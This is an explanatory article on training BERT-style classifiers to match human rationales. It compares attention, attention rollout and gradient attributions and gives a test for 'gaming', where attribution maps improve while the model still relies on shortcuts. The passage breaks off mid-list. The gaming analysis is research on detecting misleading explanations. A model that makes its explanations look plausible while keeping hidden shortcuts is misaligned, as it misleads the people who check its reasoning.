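# Training models to match human rationales: which attribution methods resist gaming

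## Human rationales, attribution maps and what counts as gaming

Explanation regularisation trains a classifier on people's reasons as well as their labels. *BERT, are you paying attention?* (Herrewijnen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) uses the movie review "I hate this movie" as its worked example for classifying reviews as positive or negative. An annotator labels the review negative and marks "hate" as the reason; the marked word is the *human rationale*. Ordinary training uses only the label, which a classifier can get right in many ways. Suppose that unhappy reviewers in the training data tend to write "movie" and happy ones "film". A classifier that learns to treat "movie" as a bad sign will get this review right and "I love this movie" wrong. "Movie" is then a *shortcut*, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not part of the intended task.

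Explanation regularisation tries to close off such routes. During training, an *attribution method* (a procedure that scores how much each part of an input contributed to the output) produces a map over the four words, and a penalty grows as the map departs from the annotator's marks. A classifier whose map highlights "hate" is then meant to base its decision on "hate" too, but training can improve the map without changing the basis of the decision.

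### What happens inside the classifier

BERT, a language model often used in this research, is a type of neural network called a transformer. It splits a text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and adds a classification token, written CLS, at the start. It turns each token into a vector, or list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of *layers*, each of which revises them. A token's vector after a given layer is its *hidden state* at that layer.

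Within a layer, each position takes in information from all the others, and its *attention weights*, which sum to one, set how much comes from each. Every layer has several attention heads with their own weights, so researchers often average over the heads to get one score per token. A *residual connection* then adds the attention output to the position's incoming vector, so the position keeps much of its old content even when most of its attention goes to other positions. After the last layer, a small classification head converts the hidden state at the CLS position into probabilities for "positive" and "negative".

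In this design, the attention weights from the CLS position to the four words are an imperfect attribution map, because by the upper layers the hidden state at "hate" also contains information from "I", "this" and "movie". *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark of seven text datasets with human rationales, suggests that this mixing is why attention weights often fail to explain predictions.

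Another kind of map uses the gradient of the output with respect to the input, which measures how fast the probability of "negative" would change if the numbers representing one word, or one pixel in an image, changed slightly. Top-layer attention is a *local* attribution because it comes from a single layer, whereas an input gradient is *global* because its calculation runs back through every layer to the input. Attention rollout, which combines the attention weights of successive layers, is also global.

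### The joint and the constrained objective

The usual recipe, *joint training*, adds two losses and minimises the sum:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cls}}(\theta) + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{expl}}(\theta)$$

θ stands for the network's trainable weights. The classification loss is normally the cross-entropy. If the classifier gives "negative" a probability of 0.8 for the example review, this loss is −ln 0.8, or about 0.22. The explanation loss measures the disagreement between the human rationale and the *guided attribution*, meaning the attribution method whose output the loss supervises. The penalty weight λ sets how much that disagreement counts, and λ = 0 gives ordinary training. Rationales are needed only during training.

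Choosing λ is difficult because the two losses have different scales, and the scale of the explanation loss also changes with the length of the texts and the number of marked words. *Training-Time Explainability for Multilingual Hate Speech Detection* (2026) tries nine values between 0.001 and 10 and chooses among them by F1, a classification score that balances missed cases against false alarms. This is a sensible way to get a good classifier, but it can select a λ that leaves the explanation loss high.

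*Constrained training* removes that possibility:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathcal{L}_{\text{cls}}(\theta)\quad \text{subject to}\quad \mathcal{L}_{\text{expl}}(\theta)\le b$$

Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, use both objectives. To set the bound b, they first train on the explanation loss alone and choose a value near the lowest loss reached. They then solve the problem by Lagrangian relaxation, so the training procedure adjusts the penalty weight instead of the experimenter fixing it. The weight rises while the explanation loss exceeds b and falls once the loss drops below b. The classifier therefore has to fit the labels as well as it can while keeping its attribution map in close agreement with the rationales.

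### Scoring a map against a marked word

The annotator's marks are binary, and for the example review they are 0, 1, 0, 0. Attention weights sum to one, so the target must too, and Ferreira and colleagues divide each entry by the number of marked tokens. This changes nothing when only one word is marked. If the annotator had marked both "hate" and "movie", each would have a target of 0.5.

Other researchers, including Herrewijnen and colleagues, apply a softmax, which exponentiates every entry and divides by the total. The target becomes roughly 0.475 for "hate" and 0.175 for each of the other three words, so a map that fits it perfectly still has over half its weight on unmarked words. In a review of a hundred words with one marked, the softmax target is about 0.027 for the marked word and 0.010 for each of the rest, which is close to uniform.

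A scoring function then turns the map and target into one number. *ER-TEST* (Joshi, Chan and colleagues, 2022), a framework for testing explanation regularisation on unfamiliar data, describes six such functions. The table applies four common ones to three invented maps of the sentence "I hate this movie", with the target 0, 1, 0, 0. The word scores, in sentence order, are 0.10, 0.30, 0.20, 0.40 in map A; 0.20, 0.40, 0.15, 0.25 in map B; and 0.02, 0.94, 0.02, 0.02 in map C. In the formulas, *a* is the map, *r* the target and *n* the number of words.

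| Scoring function | Formula | Map A | Map B | Map C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute error | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_t \lvert a_t-r_t\rvert$ | 0.350 | 0.300 | 0.030 |
| Squared error | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_t (a_t-r_t)^2$ | 0.175 | 0.121 | 0.001 |
| KL divergence | $\sum_t r_t \ln(r_t/a_t)$ | 1.20 | 0.92 | 0.06 |
| Order loss | $\sum_{t\,\text{marked}} \big(\min(a_t/\max_{j\,\text{unmarked}} a_j-1,\,0)\big)^2$ | 0.063 | 0 | 0 |

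Absolute error counts every unit of misplaced weight equally, while squared error gives larger misses more influence. In map A, the shortfall on "hate" makes up half of the absolute error and 70 per cent of the squared error. KL divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are, depends here only on the score of "hate", because words with a target of zero drop out of the sum. It grows without limit as that score approaches zero. *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026), a study of hate speech detection, also uses reverse KL divergence, which swaps map and target. The reverse version is infinite whenever the map puts weight on a word whose target is exactly zero, so in practice it needs a softened target.

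Order loss is much less strict. It is zero when every marked word scores higher than every unmarked one, so map B satisfies it with only 0.40 on "hate". Joshi and colleagues consider it especially useful when the rationales are noisy, for instance when annotators have marked words that do not matter.

### Where the idea came from

The practice began as a way to reduce annotation effort. In *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007) argued that a person who has read a review to label it has already found the reasons for the label, and may as well highlight them. They asked annotators to mark the words and phrases that would tell someone whether to see the movie. One author marked up 1,800 reviews, with a mean of 8.55 phrases per review. In a separate timing study, most annotators took about twice as long when they marked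 rationales as when they only labelled the reviews.

Their classifier was a linear support vector machine, which gives each word a weight and sums the weights. For each marked phrase, they made a contrast review by deleting the phrase ("I this movie", in the running example) and required the classifier to be more confident about the original than about the contrast, by a set margin. With 1,600 training reviews, accuracy rose from 88.5 to 92.2 per cent.

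Gaming in the sense that matters here could hardly arise in that set-up. In a linear classifier, the contribution of "hate" is the difference in score between "I hate this movie" and "I this movie", so constraining the explanation also constrains the behaviour. This equivalence doesn't hold in a deep network, where the attribution map is a separate calculation that may not track what the output depends on.

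In 2007, Zaidan and colleagues also found that ordinary classifiers trained only on the marked phrases did worse than classifiers trained on reviews with those phrases removed, so the unmarked text evidently held plenty of usable evidence. Annotators also differed in thoroughness, averaging from 5.02 to 11.36 marked phrases per review. Unmarked words can therefore be relevant, although absolute and squared error treat them as irrelevant.

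Ten years later, *Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) had a different purpose, which was to train neural networks that would not fail when conditions changed. It cites a model for pneumonia patients that had learned to treat asthma as a sign of lower risk. The pattern was real in the data because asthmatic patients had received more intensive care, but using it to decide who needed that care would have been dangerous. Annotators mark the features that should *not* matter, and the explanation loss is the squared input gradient at those features. The method shrinks gradients on irrelevant features rather than enlarging them on relevant ones, because a classifier far from its decision boundary can have small gradients even on the features it should use. In most experiments the penalty weight was 1,000, which brought the explanation loss and the prediction loss to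 a similar size.

*Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations* (Ross, 2018) named the general strategy explanation regularisation. Later work on text, including work by Joshi and colleagues, looked for the benefit mainly on out-of-domain test data, which comes from a different source than the training data.

Ross and colleagues argued in 2017 that if explanations faithfully describe a model's behaviour, then constraining the explanations should also correct the behaviour. The condition holds by construction for a linear classifier, but researchers have to check it for a transformer.

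### Plausibility and faithfulness

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish an explanation's *plausibility*, which is how convincing it is to people, from its *faithfulness*, which is how accurately it reflects the process that produced the prediction. Researchers had often conflated the two. To illustrate the danger, they describe a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a plausible explanation that has little to do with how the model made the prediction. Their *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) adds that an explanation can be plausible whether or not the prediction is correct.

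They also argue that human judgement has no place in a test of faithfulness, because people who could tell by inspection whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. This matters for explanation regularisation, which trains directly on human judgement. After such training, a map's agreement with the rationales is evidence that the explanation loss went down, but on its own of little else.

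Studies in this field measure plausibility as agreement with the human rationale, most often by the *plausibility AUC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen marked word outscores a randomly chosen unmarked one. In map A, "hate" outscores "I" and "this" but not "movie", so the AUC is two out of three, or 0.67. Random scores give 0.5 on average. The measure ignores the size of the gaps between scores, so maps B and C both reach 1.0. AUC can make a map look better than it is when a long text has few marked words, so some studies also report average precision, which is stricter about unmarked words near the top of the ranking.

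Faithfulness is harder to measure because nobody has the model's true reasons to compare against. DeYoung and colleagues use two erasure tests, each of which starts from the words that the map itself ranks highest:

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = p(\text{full text}) - p(\text{text without those words})$$

$$\text{sufficiency} = p(\text{full text}) - p(\text{those words alone})$$

Here *p* is the probability of the label that the model predicted for the full text. Suppose a classifier's top word is "hate", and it gives "negative" a probability of 0.95 for "I hate this movie", 0.40 for "I this movie" and 0.90 for "hate" alone. Comprehensiveness is 0.95 − 0.40 = 0.55 and sufficiency is 0.95 − 0.90 = 0.05. High comprehensiveness is good because it means that removing the words lowered the probability a lot, but low sufficiency is, confusingly, also good, because it means that the words alone nearly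 reproduced the prediction. For maps with graded scores, DeYoung and colleagues repeat the calculation with the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of tokens and average the results.

Their own figures show that, within a single trained network, one attribution method can score higher than another on one property and lower on the other. On movie reviews, attention weights agreed with human rationales better than LIME scores did (0.417 against 0.280 on a precision-based measure), but LIME's top words had higher comprehensiveness (0.187 against 0.129). LIME explains a prediction by running the model on many altered copies of the input and fitting a simple model to its outputs. SHAP, another common method, averages a word's effect on the output over many combinations of the other words being present or absent.

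None of these measures is conclusive on its own. Deleting "hate" from "I hate this movie" leaves "I this movie", which is ungrammatical, so some of the drop in probability may come from the odd input rather than the loss of "hate". More generally, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that every measure of faithfulness is a proxy with its own assumptions, and that different proxies can lead to different conclusions about the same explanation.

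### A test for gaming

Attribution maps can change without a matching change in the model's behaviour. *Gaming* is when this happens under an explanation loss, so that the loss falls but the classifier relies on the rationale no more than before. The term doesn't imply intent. Training reduces the total loss, and changing the map alone may be the easiest way to do that.

Nobody can observe reliance directly, so the definition needs a test. Ferreira and colleagues, who call gaming "hacking" the explanation loss, propose checking the trained classifier with *held-out attributions*, methods that played no part in training. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) judge behaviour separately from explanations and conclude that agreement with rationales alone cannot show that the training worked. By these two checks together, gaming has occurred if, compared with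 a classifier trained without the explanation loss, the guided attribution moves towards the human rationale but held-out attributions and behaviour do not.

The two imaginary classifiers below have the same guided map, map C, and both assign a probability of 0.95 to the correct label for "I hate this movie".

| Check | Relies on "hate" | Still relies on "movie" |
|---|---|---|
| Plausibility AUC, guided attribution | 1.00 | 1.00 |
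| Plausibility AUC, held-out attribution | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Comprehensiveness | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| Sufficiency | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| Probability of "negative" for "I love this movie" | 0.10 | 0.80 |

The two look equally good if judged only by the first row or by accuracy on reviews like those in the training data.

Some patterns that resemble gaming have other causes. If neither the guided nor the held-out attributions improve, the penalty was too weak or too hard to satisfy. If the held-out attributions stay the same but the behaviour improves, the held-out method may have missed a real change. Herrewijnen and colleagues acknowledge that SHAP may be unable to detect subtle changes in how a model decides. Higher accuracy on out-of-domain data is weak evidence that the model relies more on the rationale, because supervision with randomly chosen words can also raise it. A better behavioural check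 uses a known shortcut that the experimenter can make point to the wrong label, as the last row does by keeping "movie" and replacing "hate" with "love".

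## Which computations attention, attention rollout and input gradients constrain

An explanation loss can only constrain computations that affect the guided attribution map. If part of the network influences the prediction but not the map, training can lower the explanation loss without changing that part, and the model can keep using a shortcut that runs through it. Top-layer attention, attention rollout and input gradients differ greatly in how much of the network affects them.

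Training adjusts the weights using *backpropagation*, which works backwards from a loss to calculate how much a small change in each weight would raise or lower it. A weight that has no effect on the map gets no gradient from the explanation loss. Even when a lower layer gets a gradient, it may push the layer towards a better-looking map without discouraging it from passing on the shortcut.

### What one layer computes

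Each attention head multiplies every hidden state by three learned matrices to obtain a *query*, a *key* and a *value*. The match between one position's query and another position's key sets the attention weight, which then multiplies the value. In the notation of Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, ignoring the constant terms, position *i* has these attention weights and receives this output:

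$$\alpha_{ij}^{h}=\operatorname{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i^{h}\cdot k_j^{h}}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right),\qquad \text{output}_i=\sum_h\sum_j \alpha_{ij}^{h}\,x_j W_V^{h}W_O^{h}$$

Here *h* indexes the heads, $x_j$ is the hidden state at position *j*, and $d_h$ is the length of a head's vectors, usually 64. $W_V$ produces the values, and $W_O$ converts them back to the size of a hidden state. The attention weights depend only on queries and keys, but the vector each position receives also depends on $W_V$ and $W_O$.

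The residual connection then adds the old hidden state, and *layer normalisation* rescales the result. Finally, a *feed-forward block* applies a non-linear function to each position separately. Feed-forward networks contain about two-thirds of the weights in a typical layer, according to *Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers through the Lens of Attention Maps* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2023).

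### Top-layer attention

The simplest guided attribution takes the attention weights of the CLS position in the last layer *L* and averages them over the *H* heads:

$$a_j=\frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\alpha^{(L,h)}_{\text{CLS},\,j}$$

Researchers choose the CLS position because the classification head uses that position's final hidden state. They agree less about which heads and layers to supervise. Herrewijnen and colleagues list studies that supervise every head in every layer, some heads in each layer, or only the final layer. Ferreira and colleagues take the last approach.

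Such a map can be badly misleading when lower layers mix information from different words, as a toy network shows. The network has two layers, one head and three tokens (CLS, a marked word *a* and an unmarked word *b*), with the following attention weights.

| | to CLS | to *a* | to *b* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, from CLS | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Layer 1, from *a* | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Layer 1, from *b* | 0 | 0 | 1 |
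| Layer 2, from CLS | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

Suppose for now that the network has no residual connections and that values pass through unchanged. After layer 1, position *a* holds 0.1 of word *a* and 0.9 of word *b*. In layer 2, CLS takes 0.9 of that mixture and 0.1 of what is at position *b*, so the two words' true shares in the final CLS state are:

$$a:\ 0.9\times0.1=0.09\qquad\qquad b:\ 0.9\times0.9+0.1\times1=0.91$$

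The top-layer map gives 0.9 to *a* and 0.1 to *b*, which is almost exactly the wrong way round.

Let *p* be the weight from CLS to *a* in layer 2, and *s* the weight from *a* to itself in layer 1. The true share of *a* is *ps*, but its score on the map is *p*. Raising *p* from 0.9 to 1 would completely satisfy the explanation loss, but if *s* stayed at 0.1, the true share of *a* would rise only from 0.09 to 0.10.

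Backpropagation sends gradients from this loss into layer 1, because the queries and keys in layer 2 are computed from layer 1's output. Those gradients push layer 1 towards whatever makes CLS attend more to position *a*, regardless of which word's content is there. Ferreira and colleagues suspect that classifiers game top-layer attention in this way, while the computations that people would find implausible stay in the lower layers.

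Supervising the CLS weights in every layer would not remove the gap. In the toy network, *b* enters position *a* through the layer 1 weights *from a*, which a loss on the CLS weights does not constrain.

This kind of mixing is substantial in BERT. In *On Identifiability in Transformers*, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) calculated how sensitive each hidden state was to each input token in 408 short texts. A position's own token accounted for a median of 30.6 per cent of the total sensitivity after the first layer, 14.4 per cent after the sixth and 10.7 per cent after the last. It was usually still the largest single contributor, but in the last two layers another token contributed more in about 30 per cent of cases.

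The same experiments also provide the best defence of attention maps. A linear transformation followed by a nearest-neighbour search recovered the right token from 93 per cent of last-layer hidden states, so a position keeps a strong trace of its own word. But this is little evidence of which part of the hidden state the classifier uses, and Brunner and colleagues doubt that recovering a word from a hidden state is enough to equate the two. They also studied BERT as pre-trained, without an explanation loss that might favour more mixing between positions.

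Even without mixing in the lower layers, top-layer attention would only loosely constrain how much each token affects the prediction. Suppose CLS gives 0.9 of its attention to *a* and 0.1 to *b*, but $W_V$ and $W_O$ turn the hidden state at *a* into a vector of length 0.1 and the one at *b* into a vector of length 2. Then *a* contributes a vector of length 0.09 and *b* one of length 0.20. Averaging over heads loosens the constraint further. If eleven of twelve heads attend only to *a* and the twelfth only to *b*, the averaged map gives *a* 0.92, even if the classification head mainly uses the twelfth head's output.

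In long texts, the attention weights can sometimes change without affecting the output. For example, if three words have the single-number values 1, 2 and 3, attention weights of 0.45, 0.10 and 0.45 give an output of 2, and so do weights of 0.05, 0.90 and 0.05. If the middle word is the marked one, switching to the second set of weights raises its score from 0.10 to 0.90 but changes nothing after the attention step.

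Brunner and colleagues prove that this is a general property. With *T* for the matrix whose rows are the transformed values $x_jW_VW_O$, they look for a change Δ to the attention matrix *A* such that

$$(A+\Delta)\,T=A\,T,\qquad \Delta\mathbf{1}=0,\qquad A+\Delta\ge 0$$

The last two conditions ensure that each row remains a valid set of attention weights. Such changes generally exist once the number of tokens exceeds the head's vector length by more than one, which for BERT means texts of more than 65 tokens. The proof treats attention weights as free to vary, whereas a real network has to compute them with the same query and key projections for every text. It shows that such maps exist, but not that training will find them. Ferreira and colleagues train on movie-review sentences that average about 25 tokens, a length at which the proof allows almost no such changes, so mixing in the lower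 layers is the more likely route there.

Top-layer attention is attractive because using it takes little extra computation. The network calculates these weights anyway, so an explanation loss only needs to average them and compare the result with the rationale.

### Attention rollout

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, designed attention rollout to trace attention back to the input words. They start from the residual connection. If a layer adds attention-weighted vectors to the old ones, and *V* is the matrix of vectors at all positions, then

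$$V_{l+1}=V_l+A_lV_l=(A_l+I)\,V_l$$

where *I* is the identity matrix, which leaves every position as it was. The rows of $A_l+I$ sum to two, so halving them gives a new set of weights, and multiplying these matrices through the layers gives the rollout:

$$\tilde A_l=0.5A_l+0.5I,\qquad R=\tilde A_L\tilde A_{L-1}\cdots\tilde A_1$$

The attribution map is the CLS row of *R*. A word's score is the sum of the weights of all paths from that word to the final CLS position, where a path's weight is the product of the weights of its steps.

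In the toy network, the halved weights from *a* in layer 1 are 0.55 to itself and 0.45 to *b*. The weights from CLS in layer 2 are 0.5 to itself, 0.45 to *a* and 0.05 to *b*. The word scores are therefore

$$a:\ 0.45\times0.55=0.2475\qquad\qquad b:\ 0.45\times0.45+0.05\times1=0.2525$$

and the remaining 0.5 belongs to CLS. Rollout puts *b* very slightly ahead, where top-layer attention put *a* far ahead. It reveals that something is wrong, but nothing like the true split of 0.09 to 0.91.

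#### The gradient that reaches the lower layers

Ferreira and colleagues explain why rollout should constrain a network more by writing it as a recursion. Let $\mathbf{a}_l$ be the rollout scores at layer *l* and $\mathbf{h}^l$ the hidden states. The scores at one layer depend on the hidden states around it and on the scores from the layer below, so $\mathbf{a}_l=\rho(\mathbf{h}^l,\mathbf{h}^{l-1};\mathbf{a}_{l-1})$ for some function ρ. The chain rule then gives

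$$\frac{\partial\mathbf{a}_l}{\partial\theta}=\frac{\partial\rho}{\partial\mathbf{h}^l}\frac{\partial\mathbf{h}^l}{\partial\theta}+\frac{\partial\rho}{\partial\mathbf{h}^{l-1}}\frac{\partial\mathbf{h}^{l-1}}{\partial\theta}+\underbrace{\frac{\partial\rho}{\partial\mathbf{a}_{l-1}}\frac{\partial\mathbf{a}_{l-1}}{\partial\theta}}_{\text{recursion}}$$

Top-layer attention has no recursion term because its map does not depend on any earlier map. The only remaining gradients come from the effects of θ on the hidden states, and they can improve the top-layer weights regardless of what each position contains.

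The matrices make the difference easier to see. If $R_l$ is the rollout up to layer *l*, then $R_l=\tilde A_lR_{l-1}$, and the product rule gives

$$\frac{\partial R_l}{\partial\theta}=\frac{\partial\tilde A_l}{\partial\theta}R_{l-1}+\tilde A_l\frac{\partial R_{l-1}}{\partial\theta}$$

Substituting the same formula for $R_{l-1}$, and repeating this down to the first layer, produces one term for each layer's attention weights:

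$$\frac{\partial R_L}{\partial\theta}=\sum_{l=1}^{L}\tilde A_L\cdots\tilde A_{l+1}\left(\tfrac12\frac{\partial A_l}{\partial\theta}\right)\tilde A_{l-1}\cdots\tilde A_1$$

So every attention matrix in the network enters the loss directly, including the weights between ordinary words. In the toy network, the rollout score of *a* is

$$0.5p\,(0.5+0.5s)=0.25\,p\,(1+s)$$

Its derivative with respect to *s* is 0.25*p*, or 0.225 at *p* = 0.9. This recursion term rewards position *a* for keeping more of its own word. Under top-layer attention, the corresponding derivative is zero.

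This argument covers where gradients go, but not how far training will follow them. In the toy network, training can stop early if *p* rises to 1 while *s* stays at 0.1. The rollout scores are then 0.275 for *a* and 0.225 for *b*, so the marked word ranks first, the plausibility AUC over the two words is perfect and the order loss is zero. But without residual connections, *a* still supplies only a tenth of the final CLS state. Absolute or squared error would keep pushing *s* upwards, so rollout needs a scoring function that depends on the size of the scores as well as their order. The cross-checks with held-out attributions are needed to test how well rollout holds up in actual training.

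#### The strength of the residual connection

Rollout weights attention and the residual connection equally by convention, and the result depends heavily on this choice. The table shows the same calculation for the toy network with different weights on the residual connection. A weight of 0 means no residual connections, and 0.5 is standard rollout.

| Weight on the residual connection | Score of *a* | Score of *b* | Score of CLS | Share of *a* between the two words |
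|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0900 | 0.9100 | 0 | 9% |
| 0.5 | 0.2475 | 0.2525 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.8 | 0.1476 | 0.0524 | 0.8 | 74% |

The same attention weights are compatible with a network that depends almost entirely on *b* and with one that depends mostly on *a*.

Kobayashi and colleagues (2021) measured the balance in real models by splitting each position's output from the attention step into a vector from other positions and a vector from the position itself, then comparing the two lengths. On 992 Wikipedia excerpts, the part from other positions averaged 18.8 per cent in BERT-base and 16.2 per cent in RoBERTa-base, a similar model. Rollout gives attention and the residual connection equal weight, which implies about 48 per cent. The residual connection in a typical pre-trained model is therefore much stronger than in rollout, and the last row of the table is the most realistic of the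 three.

That result need not conflict with the heavy mixing that Brunner and colleagues found, because the measures differ. Kobayashi and colleagues add up the vectors from all other positions before taking the length, so opposing vectors cancel, and they look at one attention step at a time. Brunner and colleagues add up the sensitivities to dozens of tokens, which cannot cancel, and follow them through all the layers below.

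In a deep network, the problem remains even with a strong residual connection. If position *a* attended only to *b* in each of the eleven layers below the top of BERT-base, with a residual weight of 0.8, the word at *a* would make up only 0.8¹¹, or about 9 per cent, of what position *a* held after those layers.

Replacing 0.5 with a better constant would not be enough either, because the measured share from other positions ranged from 1.3 to 61.3 per cent for individual tokens in BERT-base. Training can also change this share. If the network enlarges the values that carry *b* into position *a*, more of *b* gets through, but the attention weights in that layer stay the same, and so does that layer's factor in the rollout.

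#### Values, feed-forward blocks and classes

Rollout omits values at every layer, multiplying attention weights as if every position passed on a vector of the same length and usefulness. It also omits feed-forward blocks. Although these blocks process each position separately, their input already mixes information from several words, and a non-linear function can strengthen one word's contribution and suppress another's. Kobayashi and colleagues (2023) illustrate this with a position where the third word has the most influence before the feed-forward step and the fifth word has the most after it.

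They also measured how much this happens by ranking the token-to-token contributions before and after each step. On a scale where zero means an unchanged ranking, feed-forward networks changed it by 0.21 on average in BERT-base and layer normalisation by 0.27. The feed-forward changes were largest in the third layer and the ninth to eleventh. The surrounding residual connections and normalisation tended to cancel part of the effect, so the net effect that rollout misses is probably smaller than these figures, but not negligible. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) treats rollout as a description of what passes through attention, not of how the hidden states change.

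Rollout also leaves out the step from the CLS position to the prediction. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) notes that it scores what reaches CLS regardless of which class has the highest output. For the review "I hate this movie", the map would be the same for "positive" as for "negative". Rollout therefore cannot distinguish a word that supports the predicted label from one that counts against it, or from one that reaches CLS but has no effect on the classification head. The definition in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) requires scores for one chosen output, so by that definition attention and rollout are at best maps of an intermediate step.

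Attention and rollout maps can still be informative. Abnar and Zuidema trained a six-layer transformer to predict whether a verb should be singular or plural, then replaced each word in turn with a blank token to see how much the prediction changed. These effects had a rank correlation with the last layer's map of 0.29 for raw attention and 0.71 for rollout. They also compared the maps with input gradients on a small BERT-type model trained for sentiment, which is much closer to the classifiers in this field. The correlation was only 0.09 for raw attention and 0.13 for rollout. Abnar and Zuidema warn that rollout rests on many simplifying assumptions.

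Better attribution maps exist, but they are hard to train on. Ferreira and colleagues use two of them, ALTI and DecompX, for checking. ALTI includes the values, the residual connection and the first layer normalisation, and DecompX also includes the feed-forward blocks. On long texts, each method either took too long or ran out of memory on a large graphics processor, even with only two texts at a time.

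Rollout takes little computation. The map needs only the CLS row, so the calculation can start at the top layer and multiply one row by one matrix per layer. Abnar and Zuidema state that the computation is proportional to the number of layers times the square of the number of tokens. For twelve layers and 512 tokens, that is about 3 million multiplications, compared with tens of billions for running BERT-base on the same text. However, the software must keep every layer's attention matrices, which rules out some of the fastest implementations of attention.

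### Input times gradient

The third method starts from the output. With *f* for the network's output for the label and *x* for the vectors that represent the input words, the attribution is

$$x\odot\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}$$

where ⊙ multiplies the two entry by entry. Adding the products for one word gives that word's score, which can be negative. *Robust Explainability* (2021), a tutorial on gradient methods, describes the multiplication by the input as a filter that does not depend on the model and may make the map less noisy. Ferreira and colleagues leave the rationale as zeros and ones when they train on this method, instead of scaling it to sum to one as they do for attention.

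In a linear network with no constant term, the scores are each word's exact contribution to the output. Take the toy network without residual connections once more, hold its attention weights fixed, and let the classification head compute a weighted sum *u* · *h* of the final CLS state *h*. Then

$$f=0.09\,(u\cdot x_a)+0.91\,(u\cdot x_b)$$

If *u* · *x* equals 1 for both words, input times gradient gives 0.09 to *a* and 0.91 to *b*. This is the true split, which top-layer attention reversed and rollout blurred. If *u* · *x* is instead zero for *b*, because its vector contains nothing that the head uses, then *b* scores zero however much attention it gets.

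In a real network, the attention weights also change with the input, and the gradient accounts for this as well as for values, residual connections, normalisation and feed-forward blocks. The next table shows how an explanation loss on each method can affect each part of a BERT classifier. "Direct" means that the part is used to calculate the map itself, and "indirect" means that it affects the map only by changing the hidden states from which later attention weights are computed.

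| Part of the network | Top-layer attention | Attention rollout | Input times gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries and keys, lower layers | Indirect | Direct | Direct |
| Values and feed-forward blocks, lower layers | Indirect | Indirect | Direct |
| Queries and keys, top layer | Direct | Direct | Direct |
| Values and feed-forward block, top layer | None | None | Direct |
| Classification head | None | None | Direct |

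The gaps in the two attention columns matter because the model applies the top layer's values, that layer's feed-forward block and the classification head after it computes the last attention weights. The classification loss can train these parts to use a shortcut, while the explanation loss has no effect on them.

An input gradient covers every part of the network, but it reflects only very small changes to the input. Deleting "hate" from a review, or swapping it for "love", is a large change, so a gradient of zero for "hate" doesn't by itself show that either edit would leave the output unchanged.

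#### Differentiating through a backward pass

The map already contains a derivative, so training on it requires the derivative of a derivative. A network with one input number shows how that works:

$$f(x)=w_2\max(0,\;w_1x+c)$$

The function max(0, ·) is the *ReLU*, a common non-linear function that keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. With $w_1=2$, $w_2=3$, $c=0$ and $x=0.5$, the output is 3. A first backward pass gives the input gradient, $w_1w_2=6$, and multiplying it by $x$ gives an attribution of 3. Training the model to reduce this gradient requires the gradient's derivatives with respect to the weights, which a second backward pass computes. They are 3 for $w_1$ and 2 for $w_2$, so shrinking either weight makes the output less sensitive to the input.

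The constant *c* and the input *x* do not appear in $w_1w_2$, so a penalty on the plain gradient does not affect them. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) shows that this holds for ReLU networks of any depth. Such a network is a chain of weight matrices and gates that are either open or closed, and small changes to the input or the constants usually do not change which gates are open. A gradient penalty therefore gives no training signal to the constants or to whatever produced the network's input. A penalty on the gradient multiplied by the input does affect *x*, because the attribution is then $xw_1w_2$, which changes at a rate of 6 with respect to *x*.

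In a text classifier, *x* is a word's vector from a table that the network also learns. A loss on input times gradient can therefore fall because the network responds less to an unmarked word or because that word's vector shrinks. In the one-number network, shrinking *x* also reduces the output, so it is a real change in behaviour, not gaming. But it also affects texts where an annotator marked the word, because the classifier uses the same vector wherever the word occurs. BERT uses smoother functions than the ReLU, so even a plain gradient penalty has some effect on its word vectors and constants.

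Ross and colleagues penalise the plain gradient, and in full their loss for one text is

$$\sum_d\left(m_d\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_d}\sum_k\log \hat y_k\right)^2$$

where $m_d$ is 1 for an input feature that should not matter and 0 otherwise, and $\hat y_k$ is the predicted probability of class *k*. They chose log probabilities because these worked best in practice, and the sum over classes because it gave slightly more stable results than the predicted class alone.

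For a linear model, the choice of gradient method would hardly matter. Fel and colleagues prove that when the output is a linear function of fixed inputs, squared penalties on the gradient, on input times gradient and on several related attributions differ only by positive constant factors, which the penalty weight λ can absorb. Each penalty is zero exactly when the output doesn't depend on the penalised direction. The penalties differ by more than a constant factor only when the function is curved or when the network can change the representation to which the penalty applies.

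#### The cost of a second backward pass

Automatic differentiation software makes the calculation easy to write. In the PyTorch library, the programmer only has to set `create_graph=True` when computing the input gradient. PyTorch then records the first backward pass so that it can differentiate through it. The result is correct, but the calculation is slow and the recorded pass takes up extra memory.

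Etmann (2019), in *A Closer Look at Double Backpropagation*, describes the procedure as ordinary backpropagation through a network of twice the depth, in which the first half is the usual forward pass and the second half is the backward pass that produced the gradient. For a network with *L* linear layers, he counts the expensive operations as follows:

- ordinary training takes *L* operations forwards and *L* − 1 backwards, or 2*L* − 1
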